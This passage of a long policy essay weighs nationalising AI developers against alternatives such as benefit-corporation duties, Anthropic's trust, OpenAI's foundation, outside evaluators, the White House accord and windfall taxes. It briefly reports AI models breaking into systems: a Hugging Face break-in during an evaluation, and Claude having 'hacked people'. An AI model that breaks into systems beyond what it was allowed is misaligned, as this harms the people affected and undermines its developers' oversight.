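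A company that fought the tax would risk losing more, because an underpayment could raise the government's claim from 50% of the shares to 60%. Federal law also generally makes taxpayers pay first and sue for a refund afterwards, so the government would already hold half the company's votes when the company sued.

### What shareholders received in earlier takeovers

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded a 79.9% stake in return, which left existing investors with about a fifth of the company. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the stake, but he awarded Starr nothing because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would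 have been worthless.

An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017. It held that only AIG, not its shareholders, could sue over the dilution. AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue the government, which made a profit of $22.7 billion on the rescue. Investors in an AI developer might face the same obstacle if they challenged Sanders's tax themselves, because it would also dilute their shares.

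The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the same month as AIG. Shareholders kept their shares, but the Treasury received preferred shares that paid a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock for almost nothing. Fannie Mae's shares fell from about $7 to 73 cents in one trading day. In 2012, as the companies returned to profit, the Treasury changed the terms so that it collected nearly all their earnings. By 2019 the Treasury had put about $191 billion into the companies and taken out about $301 billion.

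Shareholders sued for years. A federal appeals court rejected their claims under the Takings Clause in 2022, partly because investors in such closely regulated companies had no right to keep the government out. But in 2023 a jury awarded some of them $612 million, finding that the 2012 change broke an implied duty in their shareholder contracts. The award was about half of 1% of the $110 billion the Treasury had received above what it put in.

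Northern Rock's shareholders got nothing when the British government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The shares had last traded at 90 pence, which valued the company at about £380 million, but the bank had borrowed heavily from the Bank of England. Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its loans and would offer no more help. On that assumption the bank would have collapsed, so the valuer put the shares at zero. The owners argued that the bank had been solvent and only short of cash, so the state was getting a viable business free. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in 2012.

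These cases fit the proposal by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders to nationalise AI developers after a collapse. They are a poor guide to a takeover of Anthropic as it stood in December 2026, because investors had just given it $119.5 billion and no valuer could assume that it would be bankrupt without state support.

The American railways are a closer match, because most were working businesses when the government took control of them in December 1917 to move troops and supplies. Owners kept their shares, and Congress promised each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. That was fair to a mature railway, but an AI developer that had lost money in the three years before a takeover would receive little or nothing under the same formula. Its investors would insist on a price based on future profits.

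### Should the price include profits from risks to other people?

A developer's share price reflects the profits its investors expect, and some of those profits may exist only because other people bear the company's risks. Avi-Yonah notes that shareholders are generally not liable for the harm their company does. The developer in the earlier example has a 2% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. If it never had to pay for any of that damage, the exemption would be worth about $40 billion at a 10% discount rate, or 2% of the value of a $2 trillion company.

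But if the company's AI had a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 trillion disaster, the exemption would be worth $200 billion a year. Discounted in the same way, that is $2 trillion, the full price of the company. People who think AI might kill everyone would say that the company is worth less than nothing to the public, and that paying its owners would reward them for creating the danger.

A deduction has some legal support. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took part of a ranch that was worth more because its owners had permits to graze cattle on federal land nearby. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government need not pay for the extra value, since it had created that value and could have cancelled the permits. Congress could likewise have made AI developers pay for all the harm they cause. The Northern Rock valuation similarly excluded the part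 of the price that came from public support.

This would go far beyond *Fuller*, which concerned permission to use the government's own land. Almost every company would be worth less under some law that Congress could have passed. If the government could deduct the effect of laws it never enacted, it could set "just compensation" at whatever it wanted to pay. Owners could also reasonably reply that a valuer who subtracts the harms a company doesn't pay for should add the benefits it isn't paid for. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create.

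Congress would do better to change the law before buying any developers. If it made every developer liable for the harm its models cause, and required insurance, investors would pay less for the dangerous companies, and no judge would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The law would have to cover developers that the government did not intend to buy. Otherwise investors could argue, as in the Virginia Electric case, that officials had pushed the price down to pay less. No insurer could cover a $20 trillion loss, so the market price would still include some profit from risks that the company had not paid for.

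## Does the conflict of interest strengthen the case for takeover?

Some people want the state to own AI developers for reasons that have little to do with safety. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because developers built it from humanity's collective work, and that any taxpayer bailout should end in nationalisation. That case would be just as strong if every developer were careful. The argument from conflict of interest, by contrast, is that private owners should not decide how much risk everyone else bears.

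### From private profit to public ownership

The argument has four steps:

1. Profit pushes developers to take risks that fall on the public.
2. Owners will support only the safety measures they can afford.
3. Outside regulation is too weak, or too easily captured, to make up the difference.
4. Someone else therefore has to own the companies.

The conflict of interest is good evidence that profit distorts decisions about risk and safety spending. It is much weaker evidence about whether regulation can work or whether a new owner would do better.

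Some developers have put a release before safety work. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it waited a month to publish a safety assessment, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what Google and Meta would do with AI, then gave in to the same market incentives. But how much danger this creates is a technical question about the models. If AI could do no more harm than a spreadsheet, nobody would nationalise its developers because their owners had a conflict of interest.

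Competition adds to the pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom, in which developers sacrifice safety to release the next product. A developer with no shareholders could still feel that pressure if its managers wanted to be first. Taking over one company would therefore not end the race, and the state would also have to take over or regulate the other leading developers.

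The earlier example of a $2 trillion company with a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 trillion disaster illustrates the second step. A measure that halved the risk would prevent an average of $100 billion of damage a year, but it would save shareholders at most $10 billion a year, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The public would benefit from the measure if it cost less than $100 billion a year.

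Owners may accept more caution than this implies, because limited liability would not protect them from dying in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Selfish shareholders would still give this risk less weight than a government should, since they would count only their own lives rather than everyone's. Managers can also overrule investors' preferences, especially at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

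The claim that regulation is too weak needs evidence about governments, and that evidence is mixed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes President Biden's order on reporting safety tests as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, and Trump revoked it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that in October 2026 the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. But export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and officials delayed one of OpenAI's. The federal government has considerable power over developers but few settled rules for using it.

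Regulatory capture poses a problem for supporters of a takeover. If AI companies can steer the officials who regulate them, their managers may also be able to steer the officials who would oversee them under government ownership. A nationalised developer would still have a budget to defend and experts whom Congress could not easily contradict. Government ownership would remove the private shareholders who could fund election campaigns, and it would let officials read internal records without asking permission, but it would do less to reduce the government's dependence on the developer's experts.

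Even if the first three steps are right, they show only that private owners should not have the last word on risk. Other arrangements could take that power from them but let them keep their shares. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to set out seven features that a government-led project would need. A public owner would have to adopt such features deliberately, as a private one would.

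According to the same work, one reason for government involvement is that the private sector may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure, regardless of anyone's motives. A company with no conflict of interest could still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service. People who find this argument persuasive should want the state's help with security whether or not Anthropic's shareholders profit from caution.

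### When safety pays and when it costs

Anthropic's shares rose about 16% on the day it announced a delay. If investors were rewarding the delay, supporters of a takeover can't cite it as an example of owners resisting caution, because the state doesn't need to take over a company to make it do what its shareholders already want.

A profitable safety measure raises a different worry, that it pays because it weakens competitors. These invented measures, for the same $2 trillion company, show how owners can be too keen on some measures and not keen enough on others:

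| Measure | Effect on yearly profit | Average damage prevented each year | Do the owners gain? | Does the public gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A testing fee that closes three rivals | +$5bn | None | Yes | No |
| Tighter security | −$5bn | $100bn | Yes | Yes |
| A long delay | −$30bn | $100bn | No | Yes |

The owners gain from tighter security because it reduces their own expected losses by up to $10 billion. The long delay would prevent just as much damage but cost them about $20 billion a year.

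Supporters who argue for a takeover on grounds of neglect need examples like the long delay. Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor test because it was short and the share price had several other reasons to rise. A company left to choose would adopt profitable or cheap safety measures, so it could build an impressive safety record while neglecting the expensive measure that mattered most. Evidence that investors like some safety measures therefore does not rule out neglect.

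Monopoly is a weaker reason for a takeover than it seems. If a testing fee forces three rivals to close, the obvious response is to change the fee. A state that bought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep monopoly profits out of private hands, but it would also put all three under one owner, which is more concentration than any testing rule is likely to produce.

### The government's own conflict

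The main reply to the argument is that a takeover moves the conflict of interest to the state. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of half of each large AI company. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) warned in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that the plan "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest". A government that owned shares would gain by removing regulations, suppressing competition and encouraging people to use AI where it was unsuitable. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they write, the public fund's stake would double in value, so the fund's managers would support chip sales as keenly as any private investor.

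The senator's plan involves enough money to matter politically. His office expects the fund to hold $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. If a safety delay reduced the fund's value by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 for each American. A president facing an election would not want to explain that cut, particularly when nobody could point to the disaster the delay had prevented.

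A public owner has one advantage, because it also represents the people who would suffer from a disaster. In the table's example of a long delay, a government with half the shares would lose $15 billion of profit a year, and the public would avoid $100 billion of damage. A government that counted both would approve the delay, but one that judged its fund managers by their returns would make the same decision as a private investor. Senator Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by making public safety one of the commission's goals and barring its members from owning AI shares. Those provisions deal with personal gain better than with pressure from voters who want their payments.

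Nathan Sanders and Schneier give two examples of public owners that behaved like private ones. They argue that Norway's sovereign wealth fund has not steered the oil companies it invests in towards greener policies, and that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They also say American public pension funds put returns ahead of the public interest because their managers have a legal duty to earn money.

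Sanders and Schneier's Norwegian example supports a broader point than the one they make. Any government that relies on AI revenue has a reason to want more AI, whether or not it owns shares in AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests abroad and usually holds only a small part of each company, so it could not have dictated policy to most of them. The state's two-thirds holding in the oil company Equinor is a closer match to a government takeover. But Norway also takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, so its government would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. The energy taxes that Sanders and Schneier prefer for AI could create the same dependence.

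Huddleston and DeHaven describe how the conflict could spread through a government, even to officials who own no shares. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a state-backed company, and a procurement office might buy from that company instead of a better or safer competitor. This would be hard to detect, because a regulator that never opens an investigation leaves little evidence of its reasons.

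In June 2026, Schneier and Sanders objected to the government owning shares in companies whose value it would want to protect. Eleven weeks later, in August, they called for the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because the August plan applies only after the companies' value has collapsed and would turn them into public agencies with no share price.

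But an agency can become attached to a technology without owning shares in it, because its budget, staff and standing with Congress all depend on the technology's success. Schneier and Sanders want publicly owned developers to make AI as useful to society as possible, which would give officials a reason to favour releasing models. They also want Congress to supervise the work more closely than venture capitalists did. Congress would have to, because there would no longer be investors to object to waste or competitors to expose failure.

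### Thierer's and Sacks's objections

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes every form of public ownership, including small voluntary stakes. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea in a post reported in Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). Both worry mainly about political power.

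Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening. He thought a government AI could rewrite history, carry out mass surveillance of Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer added that a small stake can bring a lot of influence. The Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and officials could similarly pressure an AI developer over what its model tells users.

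Supporters of a takeover can answer that private ownership has not kept AI separate from political power. Elon Musk ran xAI while he had authority over federal procurement and the staffing of regulators, which *Pathways to AGI* calls an extreme conflict of interest. Supporters can also propose a public project that no single official controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, and suggests that training models at one site with several decision-makers would make the models safer and harder to misuse.

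That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about fusion, but private ownership let Anthropic refuse, and win in court, when the Pentagon demanded that it remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The head of a government AI agency who refused the same demand could be fired. Unless Congress gave that person unusual protection from dismissal, a takeover would remove one of the few checks on military use that have worked.

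The objection about military aims follows from this. Congress could place a nationalised developer in a civilian agency and forbid weapons work, but it would have to keep that rule during a war, when the pressure to break it would be greatest.

In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick accuses AI investors of hypocrisy for attacking President Biden's mild AI policies and then staying quiet when Trump asked for shares. The charge does not fit Sacks, who criticised public ownership on the day Trump praised it. Even if the investors were hypocrites, that would not weaken the objection to public ownership.

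Thierer also expects nationalisation to make American AI slower and less inventive, because officials, rather than competition, would choose the winning companies and methods. People who think AI is advancing too quickly may welcome a slower pace, but they should still worry about losing staff. Anthropic's entry-level pay of around $400,000 is about twice the usual ceiling on civil-service salaries, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders say researchers who dislike public pay can leave. Those who leave might include the people who know how to secure the models, and foreign rivals could hire them. The government could avoid some of these losses by using contractors to run the laboratories, as it does at Los Alamos, where staff are not on the civil-service pay scale.

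A national AI project could also alarm other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that they might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety, or by threatening conflict. Companies in different countries are already racing, so a takeover would not start the competition. State ownership could even make a truce easier, because a government that controlled its developers could promise to stop them and keep its word. But whether other governments believed the promise would depend on inspections, and a government with a secret military programme would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

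### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has taken control of a dangerous new technology before. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and gave the commission three duties: to continue making nuclear weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by historians at the agency that later took over the regulation, concludes that these duties "proved to be incompatible" within a single body.

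Competition with other countries influenced the commission from the start. In 1953 one of its members, Thomas Murray, described a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union and warned that if the Soviets won, other countries would move closer to them. Public officials urged private investors to go faster, but electricity companies were in less of a hurry because reactors were expensive and the companies expected no quick profits.

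The consequences became clear in 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress's nuclear committee only in confidence.

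The commission approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against, on the condition that the companies settle the safety questions before the reactor could run. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program." In October 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. No dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The advisers had not predicted that fault, so the accident does not fully vindicate them, but it suggests they were right to want more tests.

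Walker and Wellock portray the commission as concerned about safety. Its staff based careful rules on the best science of the time, and its members knew that an accident could destroy the industry. But they tended to assume that someone would solve the remaining safety problems, and were less sure that anyone would build the reactors. People who run AI companies could make the same mistake, and so could a government that owned those companies.

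The government also reduced the industry's reasons for caution. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant under construction unless it got more protection. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover, a figure that Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily. The act helped victims, but its main purpose was to encourage investment. Anderson also used the act to make the advisers' reports public and require hearings on every reactor, reforms that the commission opposed.

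By the 1960s critics were complaining about the commission's rules on radiation, reactor design and the siting of plants. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and opponents of nuclear power eventually agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law splitting the commission on 11 October 1974, and its successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One of them, the NRC, has no duty to promote reactors.

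Devanney disputes that the old arrangement was dangerous. In *Conflict of interest yes please*, he argues that plants from the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. France kept its nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry during the 1970s while its state electricity company built reactors. The American split did not prevent a serious accident at Three Mile Island, where about half of the reactor core melted in 1979, four years after the new regulator opened. The stronger evidence against the commission is that it hid its advisers' doubts and lost the public's trust.

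The Lake Erie reactor also belonged to private companies, so it is better evidence about regulators that promote an industry than about state ownership. The commission's weapons plants are more relevant to ownership. They passed to the Department of Energy, and in *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst describe that department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. Military secrecy and urgency probably explain part of that record, and a national AI project might have plenty of both.

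### Safety under public and private ownership

The most direct comparison of public and private owners is *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which examined how well each group obeyed the same federal laws on pollution and drinking water. The study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The researchers used regressions to account for differences such as size, local poverty, earlier violations, state and year.

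| Facilities | Type of violation | Public facilities compared with private ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power plants and hospitals | Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority breach | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities | Health standards | 14% more violations |
| Water utilities | Testing and reporting | 29% more violations |

The percentages make some of the differences look larger than they are. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the air rules, and public ownership added about one percentage point. When the researchers included every type of large polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

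Regulators also seemed to be more lenient with public bodies. A public power plant or hospital that broke the air rules was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. The gaps the study found in other kinds of enforcement were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro offer an explanation that would apply to a state-owned AI developer. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. The public pays any fine on a public body, and a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close a provider that people depend on. Public bodies also have allies who can change the law. When endangered-species rules blocked the Tellico Dam, the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court and then got an exemption from Congress. A nationalised developer with important military customers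 might expect similar help.

Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. A small town's waterworks is very different from a well-funded national laboratory, and a missed water test is far less serious than a catastrophe. The results are still a reason to doubt that removing the profit motive alone makes an organisation safer. Davies and Probst found a similar pattern in water pollution, where two-thirds of the large facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act were public. Governments run most sewage works, so part of that share reflects how many facilities they own.

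Nuclear power provides a test of whether stronger profit incentives lead companies to neglect safety. From the late 1990s, electricity companies with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed in open markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at those reactors with how it changed over the same period at reactors that were not sold. This difference-in-differences method removes national trends that affected both groups.

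Hausman found that safety was no worse after the sales and probably better. The reactors that were sold had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Other researchers found that the same sales increased electricity generation by about 10 percentage points. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an unsafe reactor has to shut down, and they lost a lot of profit each day it was offline.

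That result counts against the idea that profit always leads to neglect, but it depended on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. An AI developer will have a similar incentive only if an accident is likely to take its models off the market. Reactor accidents are rare enough to make the estimates uncertain, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. Both groups of reactors were mostly privately owned, so the study compares two kinds of company and cannot show how a state owner would have performed.

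*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) covers nearly every nuclear plant in the world, including government-owned ones. Opening electricity markets to competition made plants much more reliable in the United States and Canada but had little or no effect elsewhere. Reliability is only loosely related to safety, but the result suggests that Hausman's findings may not apply to countries with different regulators and markets.

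The two worst nuclear accidents happened at plants with different kinds of owner. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, and its safety inspectors had little power to overrule the people who built and ran Soviet nuclear plants. A private company owned Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. Nationalising an AI developer would repeat the Soviet arrangement if the officials responsible for its success could also overrule its safety inspectors.

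## What could separate safety decisions from investors' interests without a takeover?

A private company can keep safety decisions apart from its investors' interests if someone who does not profit from a release can block it without losing their job. That person could sit on the board, or work for an outside evaluator or a licensing agency. Governments could also leave the decision with managers and owners but take away any profit from unsafe releases.

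### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This protects a cautious board if a shareholder sues over an expensive delay, because the directors can answer that the law required them to consider more than profit.

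The statute's requirement to balance profit against the public purpose does little to restrain a careless board. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they need 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At $120 a share, $2 million is about 16,700 Anthropic shares. A hospital that lost its records to a rogue model could sue for ordinary damages, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the public. Directors also win if they were informed and disinterested and made a decision that some person of sound judgment might approve. Since 2020, owning the company's stock has not by itself counted under the statute as a conflict of interest when a director weighs profit against the public purpose.

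### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only one was for sale in the listing, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and most other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
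| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a profitable but unsafe model, the board could stop them. The trust elects most of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors, so neither investors nor managers appointed them.

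But the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. They would have to learn of the danger from a company that might not have noticed it, then persuade the directors or replace them, which could take weeks.

The trustees' power has no end date, although Lichtenberg reports that shareholders can amend it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Those two groups held stock, options and awards worth nearly $390 billion at the offer price. People who could gain a great deal from a release can therefore overrule trustees who have nothing to gain, though many employees joined because of safety and might side with the trustees.

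The founders lose their special vote if the number of them in their holding company stays below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but regards it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The trust's 2025 choice of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director fits that description, because he knows how to run a large company but is not known for work on AI risk.

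### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who does not sit on the Group's board, chaired the committee at the time.

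As a condition of the change, Delaware's attorney general required the Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than Delaware law, which requires directors of other public benefit corporations to balance the two. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

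OpenAI's committee formally has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, but the foundation behind it has a financial interest in the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, the foundation's original 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $22 billion. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board when the new structure began.

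| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can overrule managers on a release | The board | The board or the foundation's safety committee |
| Who appoints them | The trust chooses most directors | The foundation |
| Does the appointing body profit from a release? | No | Yes, through its shares |
| Who could take the power away | Founders and employees together | The foundation's directors, after notifying the attorney general |

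The committee's power over releases did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. A veto over releases cannot prevent damage that a model does while its developer is still testing it. Duball, citing the New York Times, reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in.

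### Would these arrangements hold under pressure?

OpenAI's board had full legal power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, when it dismissed him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had not accused Altman of any particular safety failing, which made their decision harder to defend. Even so, the episode is the best evidence that staff with valuable shares can undo a decision that the board has the legal power to make.

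Critics of Anthropic, including some in the effective altruism movement, from which many of its early staff came, expect its governance to fail in a similar way. They argue that a company that must keep raising money will learn to please investors even if they have no votes. Amodei partly conceded this in a leaked 2025 memo about seeking money from Gulf states, writing that the prospect of future funding could give investors "some soft power". He proposed to take the money without accepting conditions and to resist any further demands from investors.

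Anthropic still needs money after the listing. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei now wants to slow by law.

Amodei answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin in October 2026. Calvin had objected that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, and that a second, weaker framework contained no binding rules on using models inside the company. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude had hacked people because of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better but defended the policy changes as necessary for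 flexibility. More broadly, Amodei argued that Anthropic runs a "race to the top", in which careful practices at a leading company push its competitors to match them. He also thought something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

That defends the managers' judgment, but the critics asked who could stop the managers if their judgment failed. Anthropic's refusal to remove its limits on military use doesn't answer that question either, because the managers themselves chose to refuse. The trust is not publicly known to have ever forced them to give up a profitable plan.

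### Embedded evaluators, audits and licences

Outside evaluators could give the trustees and directors information that managers do not control. But the "employee-like access" that Amodei wants evaluators to have usually comes with a duty of secrecy. METR disclosed in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. Evaluators can still disagree with a developer in public. METR criticized the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, which Mowshowitz covered in October 2026, although it agreed that the risk was low.

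METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. This removes one source of bias, but METR still depends on donors and on the developers' permission. No law lets an embedded evaluator stop a training run or a release.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that inspectors can report more honestly when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 of these plants over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the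 plants then polluted less.

AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. The evaluators' work would be harder to check. A second team can measure the same chimney, but it may have no correct answer to compare with a judgment that a model is safe.

Paying evaluators with public money does not guarantee their independence either. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said her superiors fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The Federal Reserve denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Evaluators need protection from their own employer as well as from the company they examine.

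Licensing would give outsiders the power that embedded evaluators lack. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before using or selling it, so a regulator with doubts would only need to withhold approval to stop it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, was not satisfied with the evidence for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The company repeatedly pressed for approval, but she kept asking for more data. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

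Kelsey could keep refusing approval because the drug company had no say over her job. But the power to refuse approval can also keep a useful drug from patients for years, and an AI licensing agency would make similar mistakes. It would also need experts who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the developers.

### The White House accord

The voluntary alternative to a licence is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of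 control:

1. Managers monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. They watch for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemicals, and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

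The fourth layer comes closest to separating safety from profit, because auditors can report problems to directors who do not run the company. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the layers requires the company to publish the results or allows the auditor to stop a release. Committee members who are independent of management can also own a lot of stock.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might be the most useful agency for enforcing a public pledge because it can sue a company for deceiving customers with promises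 it does not keep.

The signatories agreed to keep meeting to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. The accord could therefore be a useful first draft of a statute. For now, it has a similar weakness to the White House's arrangement for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that companies could choose whether to take part and that officials would not publish the details, which leaves outsiders unable to judge the safety tests.

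### Taxing windfalls

Taxes could weaken the conflict between safety and profit without changing who makes the decisions, but an ordinary profits tax would do little. If the government took half of all profit, it would halve the reward for both a reckless release and a careful one, so whichever was more profitable before the tax would still be more profitable after it.

A tax on very large profits works differently. Suppose a developer can either take a careful path that earns $50 billion a year, or take a gamble with an even chance of earning $150 billion or nothing.

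| Tax | Careful path | Gamble, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50bn | $75bn |
| 50% of all profit | $25bn | $37.5bn |
| 80% of profit above $50bn | $50bn | $35bn |

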